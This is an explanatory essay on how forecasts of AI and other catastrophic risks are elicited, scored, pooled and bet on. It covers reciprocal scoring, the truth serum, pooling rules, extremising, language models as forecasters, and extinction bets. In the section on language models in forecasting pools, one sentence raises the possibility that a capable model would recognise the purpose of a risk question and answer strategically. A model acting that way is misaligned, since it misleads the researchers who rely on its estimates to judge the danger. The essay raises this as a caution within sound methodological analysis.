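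A second study shows how teams can agree and still be wrong. In summer 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months. If both teams underestimate a danger for the same reason, each still predicts the other's forecasts well and everyone receives a prize. In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

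Reciprocal scoring also penalises forecasters for using knowledge that few people have. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen evidence that the risk of a disaster is 20%, and expects the other team to say 2%. If she cares only about the prize, she should write 2%. In the 2021 paper's model, forecasters also care about the truth, and their best answer is a weighted average of the two figures. If the engineer cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she writes (20% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 6.5%. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

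Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That calculation is too optimistic, because one person's discovery won't change the median unless they persuade many teammates, and a company's secrets are much harder to find than the paper's example, an untranslated article. The researchers also suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion and hiding who is on which team so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

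The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone with typical opinions can predict the group's views well by assuming that everyone else agrees.

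### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, proposed a method in 2004 that can reward a minority. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

so it scores well if it is more common than people expected. The average here is a geometric mean, found by multiplying n predictions together and taking the nth root. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

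For example, an organiser asks a large group of experts whether AI has more than a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. They all start out believing that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. 60% of them will have seen a worrying experimental result if AI is dangerous, and 20% if it is safe. Those who have seen such a result think the answer is yes, and the others think it is no.

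An expert who has seen a worrying result now gives a 75% chance that AI is dangerous, and so expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the group to say yes. An expert who hasn't seen one gives a 33% chance and expects 33% to say yes. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

| What is true | Share saying yes | Average predicted share | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 60% | 42.5% | 0.34 | -0.34 |
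| AI is safe | 20% | 36.1% | -0.59 | 0.24 |

An expert who has seen a worrying result expects 0.75 × 0.34 - 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.11 points from saying yes and -0.19 from saying no. An expert who hasn't seen one expects 0.05 points from saying no and -0.28 from saying yes. Both expect to score higher by answering truthfully, and the organiser can score their answers without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

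The example works because all the experts share the same starting beliefs and differ only in what they have seen. Sceptics and worried experts on AI disagree about much more than that. The method also stops rewarding honesty if people already know how their colleagues answer, perhaps from published surveys, because the predicted shares then match the actual ones and every answer scores about ln 1 = 0. It can also reward a shared error. If the worrying experiments were faulty but had impressed 60% of the experts, "yes" would score just as well. Someone with unique knowledge still loses, because one extra "yes" does not make that answer common.

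According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Frank and others found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. This supports using it to discourage exaggeration, but an honest expert can still be wrong about extinction.

### Scoring nearer events

An organiser can also grade forecasters on questions whose answers will be known within a few years, then pay them or weight their long-term forecasts based on their accuracy. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method compares forecasts with what actually happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey included several suitable questions, such as how much money cybercrime will cost and whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

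The 2022 report by Karger and colleagues proposes choosing questions by an "evidence ratio". As in a conditional tree, forecasters give the long-term risk with and without the near event. The ratio is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

difference between the two average forecasts / average spread of forecasts in each case,

where the spread is the standard deviation. If forecasters on average put the risk at 6% when the event happens and 2% when it doesn't, with spreads of 3 and 1 percentage points, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the spreads are 12 and 8 points, it is only 0.4, because people would still disagree widely whatever happened. A baseball result would score close to zero. The ratio measures what forecasters believe about the connection, however, and they could all be wrong about it.

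Short-term events may also fail to show which side forecasts better. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-term indicators, according to a passage quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If a worried forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, a sceptic gives it 50%, and it happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who had found the two equally credible would then be about 55% confident in the worried forecaster's view. The method also assumes that people who forecast accurately over a few years will also be accurate about 2100, which nobody has yet been able to check.

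### Letting a later poll decide

A market can also settle an unanswerable question by having experts vote on it later. Isaac King, who created Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, promises a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that count as experts. They will say what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing human extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. The market has stood at 38%, with only 17 traders.

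The poll can take place only if humanity survives, and even a perfectly rational expert would lower their estimate of the risk after surviving. Suppose that in 2023 two theories were equally credible, one implying an 80% risk and the other 2%, so the right forecast was 41%. Survivors should reduce their confidence in the first theory, because it implied only a 20% chance of survival. Its probability falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or 17%, and the survivors' estimate of how large the risk had been falls to about 15%. Careful voters could ignore the fact that they survived and answer 41%, since the question is about what was reasonable in 2023. But traders should bid much lower if they expect most voters to let survival influence their answers.

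One commenter on the market predicted enormous hindsight bias. Another replied that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban missile crisis without that bias. Historians of the crisis take the danger seriously, but the peaceful outcome may still have lowered their estimates, and we can't compare them with estimates from a world where the crisis ended in war.

A market that resolves on a poll taken before the outcome is known largely avoids survival bias, though it measures opinion and not risk. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders bet on whether the median respondent in the next survey of AI researchers will give such outcomes more than a 5% chance. The market's price at one point was 69%. That was an estimate of the chance of this survey result, not of extinction, and every trader could have believed that the risk of extinction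 was close to zero.

### How the LEAP report confused a vote with a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake of this kind in the first report on its expert panel, LEAP. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But as Bouchard pointed out, the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the preceding years. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal then showed why the two numbers can differ.

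Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. She expects about 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average vote share she expects is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. That is also her best answer if the organisers grade the squared error, as they did. If they graded the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case, even though she would still believe the chance of rapid progress is 23%.

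The same calculation can recover an expert's own probability of rapid progress, b, from her answer. If she had the same opinion of the panel, understood the question and answered 23%, then 20% + 65% × b = 23%, so b is less than 5%. But many people probably misread the question, which was three and a half pages long, and gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody can now tell which answers contain this mistake.

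This uncertainty affects any forecast that gives rapid progress a weight of 23%, including the range of 3.8% to 7.8% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The lower end of that range, which assumes that moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, falls to 2.4% if rapid progress gets a weight of 5% instead.

After the criticism in late 2025, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, saying that a vote in 2030 lets researchers grade the forecasts even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces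 of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

Karger's defence justifies asking experts how the panel will vote, but not asking only that. An expert who predicts an even split may expect a close call on AI progress, or may think the panel will answer at random. titotal suggests asking people for the probability of rapid progress, and then asking how the panel would vote if it happened. The organisers could grade the second answer in 2030 and publish the first as the expert's opinion.

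## Combining many forecasts into one

A panel produces many numbers, and readers usually want one. The rule for combining them can change the result more than months of argument between the panel's members. Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 7.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability | 1.6% |
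| Median | Take the middle forecast | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | Raise the combined odds to the power 1.5 and convert back | 0.2% |

The highest result is 35 times the lowest, even though both come from the same five forecasts. These forecasts would have given 7.3% in the Delphi study, which reported means, and 1% in the LEAP panel, which reports medians.

The five forecasts are odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 2.33. Multiplied together they make 1 to 873 million, and the fifth root of that is 1 to 61.4, or 1.6%. Forecasters often do the same calculation with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If P is the combined probability and p₁ to pₙ are the individual ones, then

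ln(P / (1 - P)) = a × [ln(p₁ / (1 - p₁)) + ... + ln(pₙ / (1 - pₙ))] / n.

Setting a to 1 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a larger value extremises it. The average log-odds of the five forecasts is -4.12. If a is 1.5, multiplying the average by a gives -6.18, which is odds of 1 to 481, or a probability of 0.2%.

### What each rule assumes

The mean is correct if the forecasters hold rival models, exactly one model is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives this from the same formula that weights scenarios by their probabilities. In the example, the mean is 7.3%, and 6 of those percentage points come from the person who said 30%. That is reasonable if she has a theory of how AI would escape control that the others reject, perhaps wrongly. Jackson and colleagues recommend similar averaging for formal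 models of AI risk, because nobody knows which model has the right structure. They also note that many such models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, and an average of estimates that are all too low will be too low.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who are interpreting evidence about the same question. Evidence multiplies odds, so log-odds measure how strong someone's evidence is. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), his doctoral thesis, Eric Neyman shows that averaging log-odds gives the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength. This rule responds to differences between small probabilities that the mean all but ignores:

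| Change to the five forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 7.3% | 1% | 0.64% |
| The highest rises from 30% to 90% | 19.3% | 1% | 2.9% |

The mean makes almost no use of the lowest forecast, even if the person who gave it has good evidence that the risk is 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean gives that forecast more influence, but if the person typed too many zeros, the mistake cuts the group's forecast by more than half. The median is safest when a survey contains careless answers, but it reflects only whether each forecast is above or below the middle, so it discards the rest of what an unusually well-informed member knows.

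Extremising corrects for information that forecasters don't share. Suppose two engineers each start out giving a reactor a 50% chance of being unsafe. They run unrelated tests, and each result raises that engineer's probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who saw both results would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The geometric mean of their odds still gives 80%, which would be right if both engineers had read the same test. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves a more general result for a closely related average. If some forecasters have more information than others, a small move towards the extreme is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to harm it.

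*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to move a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which applies only to the mean. When the right answer is near zero, forecasts can be too high by much more than they can be too low. If the right answer is 1% and two people are off by a factor of ten in opposite directions, their forecasts are 0.1% and 10%, and the mean is about 5%. The geometric mean of their odds is still about 1%, so it doesn't need correcting for this error.

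### Where the forecasters started

The engineers started from 50%, but few people start there when they think about extinction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that extremising should, strictly speaking, move a forecast away from the forecasters' prior, the probability they assigned before seeing their own evidence. Using 50% instead of the prior makes little difference for common events, but it can reverse the direction of the correction for rare ones.

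If n forecasters share a prior and have entirely separate evidence, the combined odds are

(odds₁ × odds₂ × ... × oddsₙ) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

Without the division, the formula would count the prior n times. Applied to the same five forecasts, it gives wildly different answers:

| Shared prior | Extremised by 1.5 away from the prior | Entirely separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1 in 870 million |
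| 10% | 0.6% | 1 in 130,000 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 99.9% |

In the last row, four of the five people have each found separate evidence of danger. One has raised their estimate from 0.1% to 30%, which requires evidence more than 400 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Together, the four people's evidence would be almost conclusive. In the first row, all five have found evidence of safety, which would be overwhelming when combined.

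The right-hand column is not credible for AI, because people who forecast AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. But the middle column uses a modest correction and still varies thirtyfold. The usual practice of extremising away from 50% also makes every small risk look smaller, whatever the forecasters have learned. An organiser who wants to extremise a forecast of extinction should therefore ask the panel for their priors as well, and should extremise only with a defensible prior.

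### The evidence comes from ordinary questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions that more than 1,300 people had answered. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. The best extremising factor for these data lay somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9. For the five forecasts in the example, a factor of 1.2 would give about 0.8%, and 3.9 would give about 1 in 10 million. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) corrected the individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence before averaging their log-odds, which gave a Brier score 26.7% better than that of a simple average. A version that also modelled differences between individuals did only slightly better, at 28.2%.

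In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, compared the rules on 899 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The table gives the average log score without its minus sign, so lower is better:

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
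| Extremised away from 50% | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Extremised away from 36% | 0.377 | 0.340 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which Sevilla acknowledged he knew only with hindsight. He also chose the factors for extremising away from 50%, about 1.5, because they did best on the same questions. For the last row he used a factor that Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden had derived mathematically, which is about 1.73 for large groups. This factor protects against the worst case if each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before.

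Another forecaster, whose earlier comparison Sevilla had built on, was unconvinced. He pointed out that Metaculus users had been markedly underconfident before 2020 but had since become nearly well calibrated, so a correction that would have helped in the past might not help in future. When he set the extremising factor using the previous hundred questions each time, extremising did about as well as the plain geometric mean over the latest two hundred. His objection is a good one, because extremising helps underconfident groups and there is no record of whether people who forecast extinction are underconfident.

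These studies support the geometric mean of odds over the mean for everyday forecasting, but the choice rarely matters much there. The two rules usually differ by less than three percentage points when the individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%. The studies provide almost no evidence about risks below 1%. Sevilla's data included only probabilities from 1% to 99%, and more than a third of the events happened. Nobody has tested any of these rules on hundreds of events with a true probability of 1 in 1,000.

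For a catastrophe, the plain geometric mean is a sensible default when forecasters have weighed the same evidence. But much of the disagreement about AI is between rival views of how it will develop, and in that case the arithmetic mean is right. Organisers should publish both means and every individual forecast, so that readers can combine the forecasts by another rule.

### Giving some forecasters more weight

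All these rules can give some forecasters more weight than others. Suppose one forecaster in the five-person example gets 40% of the weight and the others get 15% each. The geometric mean of odds is 3.6% if the extra weight goes to the person who said 30%, and 0.8% if it goes to the person who said 0.1%.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, published the best-known method for setting weights in 1991. The analyst asks experts questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each one, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The expert's weight is

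calibration × information,

where information measures how narrow the ranges are. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected pattern no better than this expert did. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The first expert's ranges miss the truth once, on the low side, and the other nine answers fall five on one side of her middle estimates and four on the other. Her calibration score is 0.68. The second expert's ranges miss four times, twice on each side, and his score is 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, her forecasts get nearly seven times the weight of his. But a perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.10 or worse one time in ten, so the second expert may just have been unlucky.

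Noise of this kind is one explanation for the forecast combination puzzle described in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, which is that a simple average often beats one weighted by past performance. A short record is a poor guide to who is more accurate. Catastrophe forecasts are even harder to weight because no analyst has test questions about extinction. Cooke's method can show which biologists know how a pathogen spreads, but not whether 0.1% or 1% is the better estimate for a pandemic that ends civilisation.

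Weighting by date has stronger support. In Sevilla's table, giving recent forecasts more weight improved on the plain mean by more than switching to the geometric mean did. Metaculus ordered its users from the oldest forecast to the newest and gave the kth user a weight proportional to e^√k. With a hundred users, the newest forecast counted about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth. Metaculus also published another prediction that took account of users' track records. It scored well over the whole period but did worse on the later questions. For AI, weighting by date is probably more important than weighting by track record, because a forecast from 2022 leaves out four years of rapid progress.

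### Forecasts of exactly zero

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, so one forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, even if a thousand other people say 30%. If someone else says 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. Tammet and colleagues point out that a program that returns 50% in this case is following a convention rather than the formula.

Organisers usually replace zero with a small number, and the number they choose affects the result. If the person at 0.1% in the example had said 0%, replacing that with 0.01% would give a combined forecast of 1.0%, while replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.4%. It is better to ask the person whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a billion. Organisers who use the mean or the median can leave the zero as it is.

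### Samotsvety's forecasts of a million deaths

In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Their figures were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 21% for something not on their list and 10% for AI. They put accidental releases of biological or chemical agents at 2.4%, volcanoes at 1% and asteroids at 0.02%.

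The forecasters produced these figures in two ways. They pooled their individual answers on questions they thought depended on judgment, and they used the best model they could construct for volcanoes, asteroids and solar storms. The page describes the pooled figures as geometric means of odds in one place and of probabilities in another, but the 9.7% for AI, which the summary rounds to 10%, matches the geometric mean of odds.

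The choice of pooling rule barely affects war, matters a good deal for AI, and determines the result for the least likely calamity:

| Calamity | Individual forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 20%, 20%, 21.5%, 25%, 40% | 25% | 21.5% | 25% |
| AI | 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35%, 40% | 17% | 13% | 9.7% |
| Alien invasion | 0.00000025%, 0.0001%, 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.00014% |

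(The published 23% for war probably includes a sixth answer, of 18%, that is missing from the detailed list.)

The members' comments suggest that part of the disagreement about AI was over what to count. One member gave a 40% chance that AI far more capable than humans would arrive within ten years, and thought a million deaths were 70% likely if it did and 20% likely if it didn't. That gives an overall estimate of 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), which explicitly included wars fought with AI. Another member doubted whether such wars belonged in the category. A third swung between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking their geometric average, which is 2%. No pooling rule can correct for people answering different questions, so an organiser should settle the definition and ask again before combining the forecasts.

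The best models also depended on judgment. For volcanoes, a count of large historical eruptions gave 1.5% to 5% a decade, while a calculation from the frequency of eruptions and the location of cities gave 0.09% to 0.5%. The forecasters settled on 0.2% to 2%. That range expresses their uncertainty, whereas the 1% to 40% for AI runs from the lowest answer to the highest, so comparing the two directly gives the wrong idea of how much better understood volcanoes are.

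Sentinel, a team that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe, now publishes weekly pooled forecasts of nearer-term events. In April 2026 its forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual answers from 5% to 25% (Sempere, 2026). They also put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 1.6%, or 2% if enough states agreed to choose the president by national popular vote. Most of that difference may come from one person, who went from 2.5% to 7%. In a pool of five, that change alone would raise a geometric mean of 1.6% to 2%. Sentinel prints the range next to the pooled figure, which helps readers notice such cases.

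### AI systems as members of the pool

Organisers can now add language models to a forecasting panel at almost no cost. Whether they should depends on how accurate the models are and how similar their forecasts are to one another.

Early models were poor forecasters, but pooling their forecasts improved accuracy, as it does for people. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a three-month tournament, the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference. On ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasts, superforecasters initially had an average Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The public scored 0.121, and the best models scored 0.122 when shown the human crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it. An organiser who adds models that have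 seen the crowd's forecast to a human panel may count some of the human opinion twice.

Superforecasters still led ForecastBench in early 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, their error was about a third lower than the best AI entry's, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also cites a LEAP panel survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

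Several superforecasters doubted that it would mean much if an AI beat the human score. That score comes from a single round in 2024, and the models now answer different questions. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. New entries also arrive every two weeks. If each of 50 entries had an independent 2% chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%. These objections apply more to the leaderboard than to the long-term trend, which is clearly upward.

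Results from Metaculus contests are similar. Metaculus titled its report on the early 2025 contest "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). A few months later, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the site's summer tournament, ahead of most of the people who entered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews studies up to 2025 and concludes that larger models and special training had narrowed the gap to superforecasters but not closed it. One of those studies found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and that most did worse than they would have by always giving the base rate. Extremising such overconfident forecasts would make them worse.

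Some researchers already use AI in place of human experts inside risk models. Jackson and colleagues describe studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks in which a language model plays an expert and estimates, for example, how much a given level of skill would raise an attacker's chance of completing one step. The method is attractive because human experts who know both AI and the relevant field are rare and expensive. The simulated estimates are coherent and can correlate closely with human ones. But correlation doesn't establish accuracy, since estimates that were all ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with accurate ones, and nobody has yet checked the simulated figures against real attacks. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the same type of system both poses the danger and estimates it. A capable model that recognised the purpose of the question might also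 answer strategically.

Shared errors limit what more models can add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

independent forecasters. Twelve people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.8 independent ones. Twelve models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2, and 241 such models, the number in Kauk's study of existential risk, are still worth only 1.2. The figure of 0.8 is invented, but a high correlation is plausible for models that learned from much the same text.

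If an organiser counts each model as a separate forecaster, the models can outweigh the people. Suppose fifteen models join the original five forecasters and all forecast 10%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 1.6% to 6.4%, and the median from 1% to 10%. Combining the models into a single forecast and counting it once raises the geometric mean only to 2.2%, and this is the better procedure until someone measures how independent the models are.

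## Bets and loans that pay before the catastrophe

Some people bet their own money on extinction. A person who expects it could never collect on an ordinary bet, so in 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested that the sceptic pay first. *Betting on bad futures* describes this arrangement, which is in effect a loan. The worried person can use the money right away and repays a larger sum only if the world doesn't end.

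Suppose the sceptic pays X now, and the worried person repays R after T years if the world survives. Both sums are in today's money, and r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A payment of R in T years is worth R / (1 + r)^T today. If the worried person gives catastrophe a probability p, they expect to make that payment with probability 1 - p, so its expected cost is (1 - p)R / (1 + r)^T. They break even when this equals X, which gives

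p = 1 - X(1 + r)^T / R.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than this should expect to gain by taking the money, and someone who thinks it is less likely should expect to gain by handing it over.

### The bets on record

The best-known bet of this kind is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. The terms are in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, first published in January 2017.

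Under the bet's rules, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky or his heirs would owe him even after a disaster with 4,000 survivors, which would count as extinction in the forecasting tournaments. Caplan also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. If everyone appears to be alive in 2030, neither man can argue that an AI is deceiving them or that the world is a simulation.

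In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, accepted similar terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn will pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. The table treats this as a four-year loan, although its term is slightly shorter.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even probability, 2026 bet (4 years) |
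|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

The second bet is the better test of belief because it runs for four years rather than thirteen, so the interest rate matters much less. At 5.5%, $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 anyway, so the break-even probability for the first bet is zero. Caplan regards that bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

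### Why accepting a bet reveals so little

A bank would have given Yudkowsky a better deal than Caplan did. At a real rate of 3%, a $100 loan grows to $147 in thirteen years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Anyone who can borrow at 3% should prefer the bank, whatever probability they give to extinction. Caplan's offer is a cheap loan only for someone who would otherwise pay more than 5.5%, and such a borrower who needs money should accept it even if they think AI is harmless. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore doesn't show that he put the risk above 35%, even if he could earn 2% elsewhere.

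People also bet for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world from ending. With $100 at stake, a joke or some publicity could easily matter more than the interest.

Colbourn's motives are better documented, because he explained them in 2024 when he made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, the analyst who estimated the risk of extinction from war. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn or an heir owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if either is alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to pay. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

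Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money and given it to PauseAI himself. Banks had turned him down for a mortgage because his income was irregular, but he could get loans backed by his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate, €10,000 would have grown to roughly €14,200 by the end of 2027, well below the €20,000 he promised Grilo. He replied that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. He also thought that PauseAI could do more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028, and he expected his own investments to more than double if the world survived. The bet is good evidence that Colbourn is sincere, but it gives little indication of whether he thinks the risk is 20% or 60%.

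The sceptic has to worry about default. If there is a 10% chance that the borrower won't pay even if the world survives, the expected repayment on the 2017 bet falls from $200 to $180, and the break-even probability at 2% interest falls from 35% to 28%. Collateral would protect the sceptic but make the bet pointless for the borrower, who would have to set aside $200 to spend $100. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using his house as security, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

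Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they would borrow if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone certain of doom. But someone who thinks doom has a 50% chance also expects a 50% chance of surviving and having to repay the debt, and may prefer to spend money on reducing the danger.

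These bets are least useful for the small probabilities that most forecasters give. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within thirteen years at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%. At 2% annual interest, the first should borrow $100 today if the repayment after thirteen years is below $133.36, and the second should lend it if the repayment is above $129.85. The range that suits both is only $3.51 wide, and even a slight doubt about repayment would eliminate it.

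### Rees against Pinker

If most people would survive the catastrophe, the winner can collect afterwards, so nobody needs to pay in advance. The parties still have to agree on what happened. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd.

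COVID-19 killed about 1.8 million people in 2020, so the number of casualties is not in doubt, and the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees has a strong claim to have won if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed naturally from animals to people. *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready*, published in The Star in June 2021, said that Rees had already won. Two weeks later, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) was still asking whether it was time to name a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

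Rees had tried to write precise terms. According to Ostertag, he defined a bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but results from inadvertence instead of evil intent. Casualties would be the highest of several health agencies' counts, and would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but not indirect deaths. Agencies can count patients, but none has established the origin of the virus to general satisfaction. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. For example, a researcher who caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples, and then carried it to a city, would have caused harm inadvertently without any laboratory leak.

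Rees and Pinker could have avoided the deadlock by agreeing, for example, that a pandemic counts as natural unless a named body finds otherwise within five years. A bet on an AI disaster would need such a rule even more, because the company responsible might hold most of the evidence.

Another of Caplan's bets settles disputes by making Caplan himself the judge. His opponent is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy but doesn't know whether the result will be very good or very bad. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that such a change has happened in any year through 2044. One test involves a fourfold rise in world output. Because the bet covers both good and bad outcomes, its terms don't show how likely Karnofsky thinks a bad one is.

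### Extinction risk in interest rates

Interest rates have the same ambiguity, but they reflect the decisions of millions of investors. Anyone who buys a government bond pays now and is repaid only if the world survives. Suppose a one-year bond would pay 2% after inflation if there were no risk of extinction. If lenders believe there is a 2% chance of extinction during the year, the break-even formula gives a real rate of 1.02 / 0.98 - 1, or about 4.1%.

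Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, a post of January 2023, used this idea to ask whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate. With the yearly risk of extinction written as a separate term, the rule is approximately

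r = ρ + h + g/σ.

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly hazard of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is people's willingness to move spending from one year to another. Growth raises the interest rate because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract savings. Extinction risk also raises it, because people have less reason to save if they may not survive to spend the money.

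With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the rate is 2%. A 2% yearly hazard adds two percentage points. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome of transformative AI as growth of 30% a year, which would instead raise the rate to 31%.

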